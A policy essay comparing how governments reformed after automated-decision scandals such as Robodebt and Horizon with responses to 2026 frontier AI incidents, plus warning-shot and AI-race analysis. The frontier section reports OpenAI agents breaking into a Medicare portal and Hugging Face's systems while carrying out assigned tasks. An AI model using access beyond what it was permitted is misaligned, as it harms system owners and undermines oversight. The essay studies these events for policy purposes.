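Politicians may act fastest for people whose anger could lose them an election. The quick response to the exam scandal, which affected hundreds of thousands of families of every class, fits this idea, as does the slow response to welfare recipients in Australia and the Netherlands. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 57 publications on inquiries and found some support for it. One study it discusses suggests that ministers are more likely to order an inquiry if the public can identify with the victims, the failings are easy to see and someone's conduct looks blameworthy.

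In two of the scandals, the victims' public standing does not explain how long reform took. Subpostmasters were respectable local shopkeepers, the kind of victims the public identifies with, and they waited longest. Unemployed people accused of fraud have little political influence, yet Michigan stopped making automated fraud accusations against them within four months of a federal lawsuit.

Timing may have mattered as much as status. Exam students all received their results on the same morning and could compare them with their friends' results. Robodebt's victims received their letters at different times, and many assumed they had made a mistake themselves. The Post Office told some subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

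Political influence did not make the reforms broader either. The students had more of it than anyone else in the table, but the only government-wide measure that followed was a transparency form that was at first voluntary for departments.

### Savings, and the cost of admitting a mistake

Governments automate partly to save money, so they have a reason to defend a system that is expected to do so. Moynihan reports that Australian officials judged Robodebt by the gross amount it recovered rather than by its accuracy, and that the expected savings became a target in practice. Carney draws on the public administration researcher Jacob Priergaard, who traces this pressure to Australia's budget process. Departments have at times had to absorb an "efficiency dividend", an annual percentage cut in their real budgets. The Royal Commission did not recommend changing the budget process.

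Savings explain why Robodebt began and why its replacement rules did not extend to the budget process, but they explain the delays in reform less well. Michigan's system was bringing in tens of millions of dollars, yet the agency stopped its automated findings quickly. The Post Office defended Horizon at enormous expense. Robodebt's actual savings were less than a tenth of the forecast, so by 2019 officials were mostly protecting projected savings in the budget.

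The cost of admitting the mistake fits the table better. Restoring teachers' grades cost the government little, and Michigan's refunds and first damages settlement came to about $41 million. In those two cases officials stopped within months. In the other three they took more than two years, and each case eventually cost more than a billion in the local currency. Dutch ministers openly worried about setting a precedent, and the Post Office had hundreds of convictions to defend. One obvious weakness of this explanation is that delay itself adds victims and raises the bill. Another is that the Dutch affair was the most expensive of the five but not the slowest.

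The British government showed the same reluctance, though without a scandal of this size. In Carney's account, it declined to change how Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, treats irregular pay dates, even after adverse findings like those in Australia's income apportionment dispute. It argued successfully that rebuilding the system would cost too much. Correcting a single rule can require such a rebuild when a department has built its service around one piece of software.

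The problem is worse for a general safeguard, because a rule covering every agency threatens the savings of departments that had no part in the scandal and have no reputation to repair. This may be why Australian ministers agreed quickly on kinder debt collection but not on a body to audit automated decisions, though the only evidence of that disagreement is a rumour Carney reports.

### Blaming people, and blaming the computer

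If a government concludes that bad officials caused a scandal, it has little reason to regulate software. The Robodebt Royal Commission wrote far more about officials than about automation. The way inquiries are designed may encourage this focus on officials. Judges and lawyers usually run them, and Goodwin and colleagues describe a concern among researchers that legal methods suit a single event with identifiable culprits and can miss pressures across a whole institution.

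Attention to individuals has not led to much punishment either. Nobody has been prosecuted over Robodebt. Andrew Williams notes that the police investigation into Horizon covered 53 people in May 2026, when its commander warned that it might take another five years.

But this explanation doesn't fit the cases where people did blame the computer. Blaming the software made the remedy more precise but no broader. After the exam scandal, ministers kept algorithms out of the next year's grades. Michigan's legislators identified the automated step that had caused the harm and banned it, but only for unemployment insurance.

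Reforms seem to become broader when people believe that other agencies' software poses the same danger. Amnesty International blamed the risk model in the Dutch affair for more than the official record supports. Yet its account probably did more to help get human rights assessments into the EU AI Act than a precise one would have. A careful diagnosis points first to a harsh benefits law, and so suggests a narrower reform.

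### Was a proposal ready?

The best-known research on this question is by the political scientist Thomas Birkland. His *After Disaster* (1997) compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and a nuclear accident in the United States. Congress had argued over proposals on liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska in March 1989 broke the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later.

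Birkland also found that disasters of similar size could lead to very different debates. Seismologists and engineers had long pressed for safer buildings, so after an earthquake Congress heard about prevention as well as relief. No comparable group of experts pressed for protection against hurricanes, and discussion after them centred on aid to the places hit.

Horizon followed the hurricane pattern. Subpostmasters and their allies had organised to clear their names and recover their money, and in 2024 parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in under five months. Far fewer people were campaigning to change the rule on how courts treat computer evidence, and it stayed in place.

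Several of the quick changes in the other scandals also used something that already existed. Ofqual had the teachers' grades on file. In 2014, Dutch tax officials had suggested reclaiming only the missing contribution, and when ministers chose a proportionate rule in October 2019, it took effect within three months. The European Parliament could add fundamental rights assessments to the AI Act in 2023 because the bill was still open to amendment. In Australia, by contrast, the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a legal framework but did not draft one, and three years passed before ministers promised to start developing one.

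Still, a ready proposal is clearly not enough for reform. Baroness Chakrabarti had drafted a replacement for the presumption that computers work, and Dutch members of parliament had asked repeatedly for a legal duty to register algorithms. In both cases the obstacle was the government, which did not want the proposal.

Birkland's later book *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) treats learning as a process that can build up over several events. For example, much of the aviation security law that Congress passed after September 11, 2001, drew on ideas from earlier bombings and crashes. The Dutch and Australian cases show faint signs of this. Dutch ministers offered refunds faster over student grants than over childcare benefits, and Australia altered its aged-care tool faster than it had stopped Robodebt. Both countries became faster at repair, but neither caught the fault before launching the system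 or continuing to use it.

### Courts forced the stop and limited the lesson

Outsiders forced governments to respond in all five scandals, through lawsuits, journalism, parliamentary questions or protest. Because every case involved such pressure, its presence alone cannot explain why one government took days to respond and another took years.

The kind of pressure applied may partly explain how long reform took. Madeleine Masterton's case reached the Federal Court in February 2019, and the Australian government stopped averaging nine months later. Michigan's agency gave way four months after it was sued. Robodebt ran for most of its three years before anyone challenged it in a court that could bind the department. Members of parliament and journalists complained throughout, but ministers found they could continue the scheme despite the complaints.

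Courts can also delay reform. The Dutch Council of State upheld full reclaims in 2012, just as a minister was trying to soften them, and its rulings gave officials a reason to continue the practice for years.

Litigation tends to produce narrow reform because a court decides only the dispute before it. If the claimant wants a debt cancelled, the government can simply concede. In Deanna Amato's case, the government agreed to the orders before a contested hearing, so no judge had to decide what the law required of other automated systems. Even a sweeping ruling can fail to change the wider practice. The SyRI judgment, for example, was followed by a broader data-sharing law.

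### Nobody had to check

A scandal usually leads to an inquiry, which makes recommendations, but it is hard to find out what happens to them. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, studied the public inquiries active between 1990 and 2017. According to Shepheard's summary in *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*, 68 inquiries made more than 2,600 recommendations and cost at least £639 million. Parliamentary select committees gave dedicated scrutiny to the aftermath of only six inquiries, or 9 per cent.

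That figure measures follow-up, and nobody has a reliable figure for how many recommendations governments carried out. Shepheard points out that failures to act on recommendations often come to light only when a second disaster leads to a second investigation. No inquiry checked whether the 1988 report on the King's Cross underground fire had been followed, and it was the inquest into the London bombings of July 2005 that discovered the report's advice on radio communication had gone unheeded.

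The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government-funded inquiries* (2018) identified 26 inquiries that had cost more than £200 million. It looked at the outcomes of ten and, according to Andrew Williams, found no organisation in government or parliament responsible for tracking whether departments had done what they were asked. As a recent example of the result, he cites the inquiry into abuse at the Brook House immigration removal centre. A year after it made 33 recommendations, its chair said the government had implemented one. The BBC could not establish whether ministers had accepted another 23, and found no information about five.

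In 2024 a House of Lords committee reached much the same conclusion. In a passage quoted by Local Government Lawyer, it said inquiries were failing too often, chiefly because "there is no obligation on government to act". Its own work illustrated the problem, because it felt it had to repeat to the government 26 recommendations, one in modified form, that an earlier Lords committee had made in 2014 for improving inquiries.

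The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) said officials had already carried out some of the 26 recommendations and accepted several others, but it would not commit to legislation. The government said the committee's main proposal, a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor inquiry recommendations, was a matter for parliament. Ministers have since begun publishing a record of recommendations made since 2024 and progress on them, and the record now includes Horizon.

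Some inquiries do lead to lasting law. Britain tightened its handgun laws after the Dunblane school shooting and rebuilt its offshore safety regime after the Piper Alpha oil platform fire. The Manchester Arena inquiry contributed to a 2025 Act on protecting public venues from terrorism. Andrew Williams cautions that parliament might have passed such laws without an inquiry. The 2025 Act's duties on venues will not apply before April 2027, almost ten years after the bombing. The lags for automated decisions in Australia and the EU are similar, so decade-long delays may have less to do with software than with how long it takes to regulate many organisations at once.

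Better monitoring would probably have helped in Britain, but the Australian case shows its limits. Australia published repeated progress reports on the Robodebt recommendations, and its welfare agency completed nearly all of the recommendations it was responsible for. Political conditions were also unusually good. Goodwin and colleagues list a change of government among the things that can affect whether recommendations survive, and Australia's new government had a strong incentive to carry out a report that condemned its opponents. The recommendations on automation still stalled because ministers had promised only to consider them, and monitoring works best when a promise has a clear end point.

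### Why narrow reforms have lasted better

Reforms can be undone after they become law. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed major reforms for years after the US Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. Taxpayers in general benefited, but few were watching afterwards, while the industries that wanted special treatment kept lobbying. Later Congresses put many breaks back. The 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines spent heavily on networks that made sense only under the new rules. Patashnik concluded that reforms endure when they dismantle the institutions behind the old policy and give powerful groups a stake in the new one.

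The scandals broadly fit this pattern. Michigan's ban on fraud findings by computer alone has lasted about nine years, and the Dutch rule on proportionate repayment has lasted seven. Both protect identifiable people who will notice if officials break the rule, and who have lawyers, a union or a court ruling to support them. General measures have fared worse. Britain loosened its limits on automated decisions in 2025, and its departments were slow to fill in their transparency records. The EU postponed its duties for benefits systems days before they were due to begin.

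People protected by a general safeguard mostly don't know it, because they can't tell which decisions would have gone wrong without it, while the agencies that have to comply know what it costs them. Patashnik's argument also suggests that postponing a rule weakens agencies' support for it, in addition to delaying its protection. An agency that has already paid for assessments and trained its staff has some reason to want the rule kept and applied to other agencies. But an agency that waited until the deadline was postponed has saved money, which gives it a reason to lobby for another delay.

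This explanation does not fit every case either. Britain's narrowest protection, the Post Office's decision to stop prosecuting, is entirely voluntary, yet it has lasted more than a decade because the scandal made prosecutions unthinkable. Australia dismantled and replaced its appeals tribunal, but the new tribunal could not stop the government from changing the rules it applied. A year later, parliament settled the income apportionment dispute by changing the law retrospectively.

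## How did governments respond to the frontier AI incidents of 2026?

In June and July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into computer systems belonging to the Australian government and to another AI company. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself in many steps, such as searching websites and running programs. Within months, Australia had promised a regulator with power to penalise AI companies, the White House had signed an accord with the industry, and Britain had proposed an international agreement. By early December, none of these had become a binding rule.

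| Response | Announced | Legal force in early December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review | 10 November | Creates no duties for companies | None set |
| Australia plans an AI safety regulator | 10 November | No bill yet | Law planned for early 2027 |
| White House accord with AI companies | 29 September | Voluntary | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
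| Britain's Manchester Compact between governments | 30 November | A proposal | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

### Two break-ins by OpenAI's models

Services Australia, which ran Robodebt under its former name, publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, through a web portal. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered non-public parts of the portal and retrieved data from them. The AI Incident Database dates the break-in to 18 June (19 June in Australia). OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports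 that there were other targets besides the portal.

The confirmed harm was small. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data or kept its access. OpenAI was assessing its own model, but Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, also called the direct effects "minor".

In July, OpenAI models under test entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This second break-in seems to have led OpenAI to discover the first, in Australia. OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), starts its account of that discovery with events after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had searched billions of past test and training runs, and its security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August.

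### Ministers learned of it three months later

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament at a senator's request.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
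| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government publishes terms of reference for a rapid review | 97 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's recommendations and announces a regulator | 144 |

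OpenAI was responsible for 83 days of the 92-day delay before the prime minister's office heard about the incident. Nearly a month of OpenAI's delay came after its security team had recorded the incident. The company then wrote to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

The government lost time too, though much less. Its procedures for cyber incidents were designed for malicious attackers, but in this case a company's research tool had broken in while carrying out an assigned task. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, officials were unsure whether the incident was new in kind, so they did not consider its policy implications early on. Some officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government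 was ready.

The public heard about the break-in roughly three months after it happened, compared with about a year and a half for Robodebt. But Robodebt's victims received letters, whereas everyone outside OpenAI depended on the company to look for the harm, recognise it and report it.

### What Australia promised

OpenAI apologised, offered money for Australia's cyber defences and set up a local taskforce. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in ways it should not. He also said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report such incidents.

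Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes the early advice that the inquiry's bipartisan committee sent to Albanese on 12 October. The committee proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and requiring companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. It also asked for a permanent parliamentary inquiry to monitor AI and review new regulation quickly. A permanent inquiry would provide some of the follow-up that most of the British inquiries described earlier lacked.

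The government's rapid review reported in the autumn. It found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It expected more incidents, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had since revealed comparable ones outside Australia, and said such events "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". The review in effect treated the break-in as a warning shot. It said the break-in mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's readiness, and called it a "galvanising opportunity" to close the gaps.

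On 10 November ministers accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that it would be able to impose "significant penalties" on AI companies for any of three failures:

- breaching mandatory safety and security obligations
- refusing independent checks of their models
- failing to tell the government quickly about cyber security incidents

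The Australian government's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would also have to assess risks, protect their systems during development and use, and keep publishing information about their safety measures.

If parliament passed all of this, the reform would be much stronger than anything Australia adopted after Robodebt. But a regulator needs qualified staff, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find them.

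### Many of the recommendations ask officials to think

The recommendations are weaker than the announcement. Under the third, the government would "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety problems, and under the fourth it would "explore options" for supporting timely reports. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they set no reporting rule and no start date. A government can carry out such recommendations in full by discussing the options, without adopting any. The Robodebt Royal Commission also used "consider" in its two recommendations on automation, and neither has yet produced a law or an auditor.

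The review also asked agencies to consider changing the criminal law, for example by creating a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that does harm and have not taken reasonable steps to stop it. This could help where nobody at the company told the model to do harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Several Australian AI experts had called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. When a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

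Ministers were also more comfortable discussing the company's failings than the government's. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the review made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". The review considered the basic approach sound but urged agencies to replace old technology, put fewer systems on the internet and share information faster. The government at first released only the recommendations, and Albanese suggested that it had withheld the rest for national security reasons.

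The announcement needs legislation to become a safeguard. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, reports that the government intends to put national AI standards into law in early 2027. This gives the plan a rough timetable, which the recommendations lack, but the government has not published a bill to create the regulator.

### Did the break-in cause the Australian plan?

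The evidence for a causal link is unusually direct here. The review's first sentence states that the OpenAI incident "triggered" it. Albanese called the incident unacceptable when he announced the regulator, and the committee cited the break-in in its letter to argue for stronger safeguards. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the regulator as a response to the breach, and White describes the new duties as a response to it too.

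Australia was already preparing to regulate AI when ministers heard about the break-in. On 15 July, Albanese had announced a national framework for large data centres and a new Office of AI to coordinate policy. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), a law firm's briefing from that week, describes rules on power, grid connections, energy efficiency and water. Parliament set up its committee in August, also before the disclosure. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review treat the AI standards it would inform as already under development.

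In July, the plan's proposed rules mostly concerned electricity and water. A consultation paper in September added safety conditions for training frontier AI, including incident reporting. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) lists frontier model safety among the subjects under consultation in early October. The regulator, its penalties and the possible criminal offences followed in November. These November additions are much easier to attribute to the break-in than the September safety conditions are, because officials may have drafted those conditions before they knew about it.

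The break-in made safety and enforcement a much larger part of Australia's plan for an AI law, though it probably did not create the plan. This fits the idea of a policy window, because Australia already had an office, a consultation and a parliamentary committee that could each take up the incident within weeks.

The plan's origin may also limit its reach. Conditions on data centres and on training in Australia give the government influence over companies that want to build there, but they would do little about a model trained and tested abroad, which could still enter an Australian website. The review recommended encouraging frontier AI companies to bring research and training to Australia to gain leverage over them. That aim is sensible, but a government competing for investment may hesitate to impose the heavy penalties it has promised.

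### Was this really faster than Robodebt?

Australia promised a regulator 145 days after the break-in, counting from the American date. It still has no general law on automated decisions, nearly three years and five months after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported. The contrast is striking because the same agency, Services Australia, was at the centre of both episodes, but it is slightly unfair because making an announcement takes less time than passing a law.

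Comparing like with like gives a mixed result.

| Interval | Robodebt | Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|
| From exposure to a promise of general rules | About 9 years 7 months | At most two months |
| From the official report or review to acceptance of its recommendations | 129 days | At most 47 days |
| From exposure to a new general rule in force | None after 10 years | None after less than three months |

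The end point for Robodebt in the first row is July 2026, when ministers said they would develop a framework for automated decisions. On that measure the difference is very large, and the change of government in 2022 explains only part of it. Labor had condemned Robodebt in opposition but took more than four years in office to promise a framework.

The second row is a reason for caution. Labor accepted the Royal Commission's recommendations within about four months, which also looked quick at the time, but the government was then slow to turn its promises into rules. The AI plan has not reached that stage.

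There are good reasons to expect it to go better. In November ministers committed to a regulator that could impose penalties, whereas in 2023 they had promised only to consider a body that could audit automated decisions. The AI safety rules would also mainly bind companies, several of the largest of them foreign, while a law on automated decisions would bind the government's own departments and might reduce their savings. In the Medicare case the government was the injured party and had no wrongful debts to repay or past decisions to defend.

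The two reforms barely overlap. The new regulator, as ministers have described it, would supervise AI developers, but the plan does not give it the power to check whether Services Australia's software treats claimants lawfully. Neely warns that "it never feels urgent" when regulation arrives in pieces like this.

The first part to take effect will be the Privacy Act's disclosure duty, on 10 December. According to Neely, official guidance interprets the duty broadly, and an organisation cannot avoid it by having someone review the program's output. Agencies elsewhere have used such reviews to avoid similar duties. But parliament created the duty in 2024, so the Medicare break-in did not prompt it.

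### The White House accord is voluntary

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*, so the accord is not only about machines that surpass humans.

The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and on 3 December the White House set deadlines for some of them. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors a month before anyone has settled the standards. Still, near and specific deadlines are better than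 a promise to consider something, because outsiders should be able to tell by February whether the companies have met them.

The main evidence that the incidents caused the accord is timing. The accord came about two months after the Hugging Face break-in and less than three weeks after OpenAI's email to Services Australia. Either could have added to the pressure on the companies, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to look cooperative that week. But the American government had begun to intervene earlier. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. That was six days before the agent entered the Medicare portal. An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework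 giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

The accord is legally voluntary, but companies are under pressure to follow it because they have seen the government use other powers to take a competitor's models off the market. Such pressure can work faster than legislation, but it is harder for anyone else to rely on because officials can apply it selectively or stop applying it without explanation. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

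### Britain wants an international agreement first

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the British Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks on AI, and its beneficial use. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on the subject.

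The case for crediting the incidents is weaker here than in Australia. Burnham warned mainly about a possible future tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The section on disclosing incidents would address what went wrong between OpenAI and Services Australia, and officials may well have had that case in mind. But governments and researchers had discussed incident reporting for years before the summer of 2026, so its inclusion is weak evidence that the incidents influenced the list.

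The compact has no agreed text, so no one can yet judge how much it would require of governments. Its most immediate effect may be on British law. In September, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham thinks international principles should come first. Dutch ministers similarly said they would not make their algorithm register compulsory while they waited for the EU's AI Act, and the register is still voluntary.

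## How far do the scandals carry over to frontier AI?

The scandals are a better guide to how governments repair a failure than to how they would act if they felt in danger themselves. None of the five put the people in charge in physical danger, and none involved a race that a rival might win. A frontier AI disaster could involve both. Leaders might act faster if they feared for their own lives, but they might not act at all if they were afraid of losing the race.

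### How two scandals score on the eight criteria

The eight criteria set out earlier describe the kind of event that might lead people to restrain AI. The table grades Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair against these criteria, assuming the larger danger is more mass errors by government software. The grades are judgements, and hindsight may have made them harsher.

| Criterion | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
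|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass: it happened | Pass: it happened |
| Timely | Pass: agencies were still planning similar systems | Pass: agencies were still planning similar systems |
| Visceral | Pass: suicides, and debts people did not owe | Pass: ruinous debts for ordinary families |
| Sudden | Fail: letters went out over four years | Fail: the harm built up over ten years |
| Unexpected | Pass: it surprised even a welfare expert | Pass: a parliamentary committee called it unprecedented |
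| Attributed to AI | Fail: the inquiry mostly blamed officials | Uncertain: campaigners blamed an algorithm, inquiries mainly the law |
| Producing backlash | Uncertain: critics fought later tools, but ministers kept automating | Uncertain: critics fought later data laws, but parliament passed one |
| Response available | Fail: the inquiry offered no draft law | Uncertain: there was an EU bill, but only from 2021 |

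Both affairs caused harm severe enough for a warning shot, but the way people experienced and explained that harm weakened the warning. Neither affair had a single day when the whole country learned what had happened. The nickname "Robodebt" implied that a machine was at fault, but the machine only divided a year's income by 26. Someone who concluded that officials had misused simple arithmetic had no new reason to worry about machine learning.

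The British exam scandal suggests that a scandal that met more of the criteria would not have produced broader reform. It was sudden and unexpected, and people blamed an algorithm. Ministers gave way in four days, but the broadest measure that followed was a transparency form. Suddenness and attribution may therefore help explain how fast a government stops the harm, but explain little about how widely it applies the lesson. One case cannot establish this, but it is a reason not to expect a vivid AI disaster to produce good rules by itself.

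### Differences that cut both ways

In the scandals, the government that caused the harm was also responsible for reform. Private companies build most frontier AI, which may be one reason why Australia promised to regulate it much sooner than it promised to regulate the government's own software.

A government can switch off its own software, but not a model that a company runs abroad, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies. AI companies also have far more money for lobbying than a benefits agency does, and a government that restrains them may worry that a rival country will not do the same.

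Most of the victims in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan were poor or under suspicion, and ministers who defended Robodebt were unlikely to receive one of its letters themselves. A frontier AI disaster, by contrast, could hurt people of every class, including those who govern. That should increase the pressure to act, although the exam students had plenty of political influence and still won only a narrow reform.

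Governments could also undo part of the harm by refunding debts, paying compensation and quashing convictions, though they could not undo the suicides. Ministers could therefore end each scandal by paying victims, without changing the rules for other agencies. Payments would not settle a disaster that had killed thousands of people, so demands for prevention might last longer.

The same irreversibility leaves less time to learn. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists, and so "Superintelligences don't give warning shots". If that is right, people can learn only from the failures of weaker systems. A country can survive ten years of arguing about welfare debts, but there might be fewer than ten years between the last survivable AI failure and an irreparable one.

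### Krueger's case for a different comparison

In a 2026 post, *Warning Shots: A Theory*, David Krueger argues that people are comparing AI with the wrong disasters. Krueger, a computer scientist and former Cambridge professor, spent six months helping set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

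Krueger notes that politicians could usually wait for a disaster before acting. Their own lives were not clearly at stake, and some may have preferred to do nothing until the public forced them to act. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, and there might be no smaller disaster first. He expects politicians who understand this to treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. On this view, the scandals are weak evidence of how politicians would respond to a threat to their own lives, because the people harmed were others.

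He also doubts that anyone has to die before governments act. In more than 15 years of following the subject, he has seen concern grow steadily, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks the main obstacle is inattention, which job losses, the break-in at Hugging Face or an open letter from scientists could overcome.

His best historical example is nuclear weapons. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. They add that historical comparisons are useful even though no two situations are entirely parallel.

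The nuclear example supports only half of Krueger's argument. It shows that leaders can recognise a danger without a warning shot, but the American government responded by building the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on the details of disarmament, and each built tens of thousands of warheads. Physicists also broadly agreed on what a bomb would do. But Bommasani and colleagues describe experts who disagree about whether the gravest AI risks are months or decades away, which lets politicians choose the more convenient view.

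Personal danger to leaders does not reliably lead to prevention either. COVID put Britain's prime minister in intensive care in April 2020 and America's president in hospital that October. Both governments spent enormous sums on the emergency, but Soares found almost no progress on restricting dangerous virus research. The dispute over where the virus came from explains some of this lack of progress, so COVID is only partial evidence against Krueger's argument.

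One reader replied to the post that most people's beliefs are emotional and change after a visceral experience, seldom because of history or abstract predictions. But the reader agreed that a real catastrophe might not be necessary, because vivid fiction could have the same effect, and suggested detailed written scenarios, short films or even a video game. Another reader supported Krueger and thought the 2028 US presidential primaries could be crucial.

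Krueger is probably right that the scandals understate how hard governments would try to protect themselves. But his argument depends on leaders believing in the danger and seeing restraint as the way to escape it. A leader who believes that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway may decide against restraint.

### Why a worse disaster might not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models that worry mathematically. In the model, two countries race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The first to deploy gets most of the benefits if its system is safe, but both countries suffer the same catastrophe if it is not.

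Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *p* the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each country, and *I* the leader's investment. *S* is the share of the benefits that goes to the country that comes second. The expected payoffs are:

leader = (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

follower = *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

A country deploys first if leading pays better than following. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *p*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it disappears when one line is subtracted from the other. What remains is the condition for racing:

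*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*)

*D* is no longer in it. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

For example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 50, the investment costs 10, the loser gets nothing and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A warning shot then persuades both countries that a catastrophe would cost each of them 400, not 200 as they had thought.

| Cost of catastrophe | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from waiting while the rival deploys | Advantage of deploying |
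|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −10 | −40 | 30 |
| 400 | −50 | −80 | 30 |

Deploying has a negative expected value in both rows, but waiting is worse, and by the same amount in each. Tan calls such situations the "suicide region" and shows that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race unless it changes the payoffs.

A warning shot could even speed up the race if each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, because greater fear of a catastrophe would then give each more reason to keep the decision to deploy out of its rival's hands. If, for example, each thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the other's only 60 per cent, the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 110 when the loss from a catastrophe rises from 200 to 400.

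### What the cancellation requires

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Two evenly matched countries are already racing, and neither can rely on the other to stop.
- The winner takes nearly all the benefits.
- A catastrophe costs both countries the same, whoever causes it.
- If one country waits, the other deploys a system that is just as dangerous.

The last of these matters most. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, its payoff would be zero. The country in the example would then prefer waiting to an expected loss of 10, and a worse catastrophe would make waiting more attractive. Tan contrasts his model with nuclear deterrence, where holding fire preserves the peace, so the damage from war deters a first strike. He argues that the cancellation would still occur with more than two players, and leaves unequal catastrophe losses to later work.

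The model also represents a warning shot as news about how bad a catastrophe would be. A real one might instead change beliefs about how likely it is, which would affect the advantage of deploying first because *p* does not cancel. If both countries cut their estimate of safety from 80 to 40 per cent, that advantage falls from 30 to 10 in the example, and at 20 per cent it reaches zero. Each country would then stop because the prize had become too unlikely to justify the investment, not because it feared a catastrophe, which it would suffer equally as a follower.

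Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to require a deposit in advance, which anyone who deploys an uncertified system would lose. In his model, this fully corrects the incentive to deploy too early if the deposit is twice *D*, or 400 when the loss from a catastrophe is 200. He concedes that nobody could post a deposit large enough to match the loss from global ruin, but thinks that smaller deposits would still help. The other is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. With the numbers above, a share of about 44 per cent would have the same effect as the full deposit.

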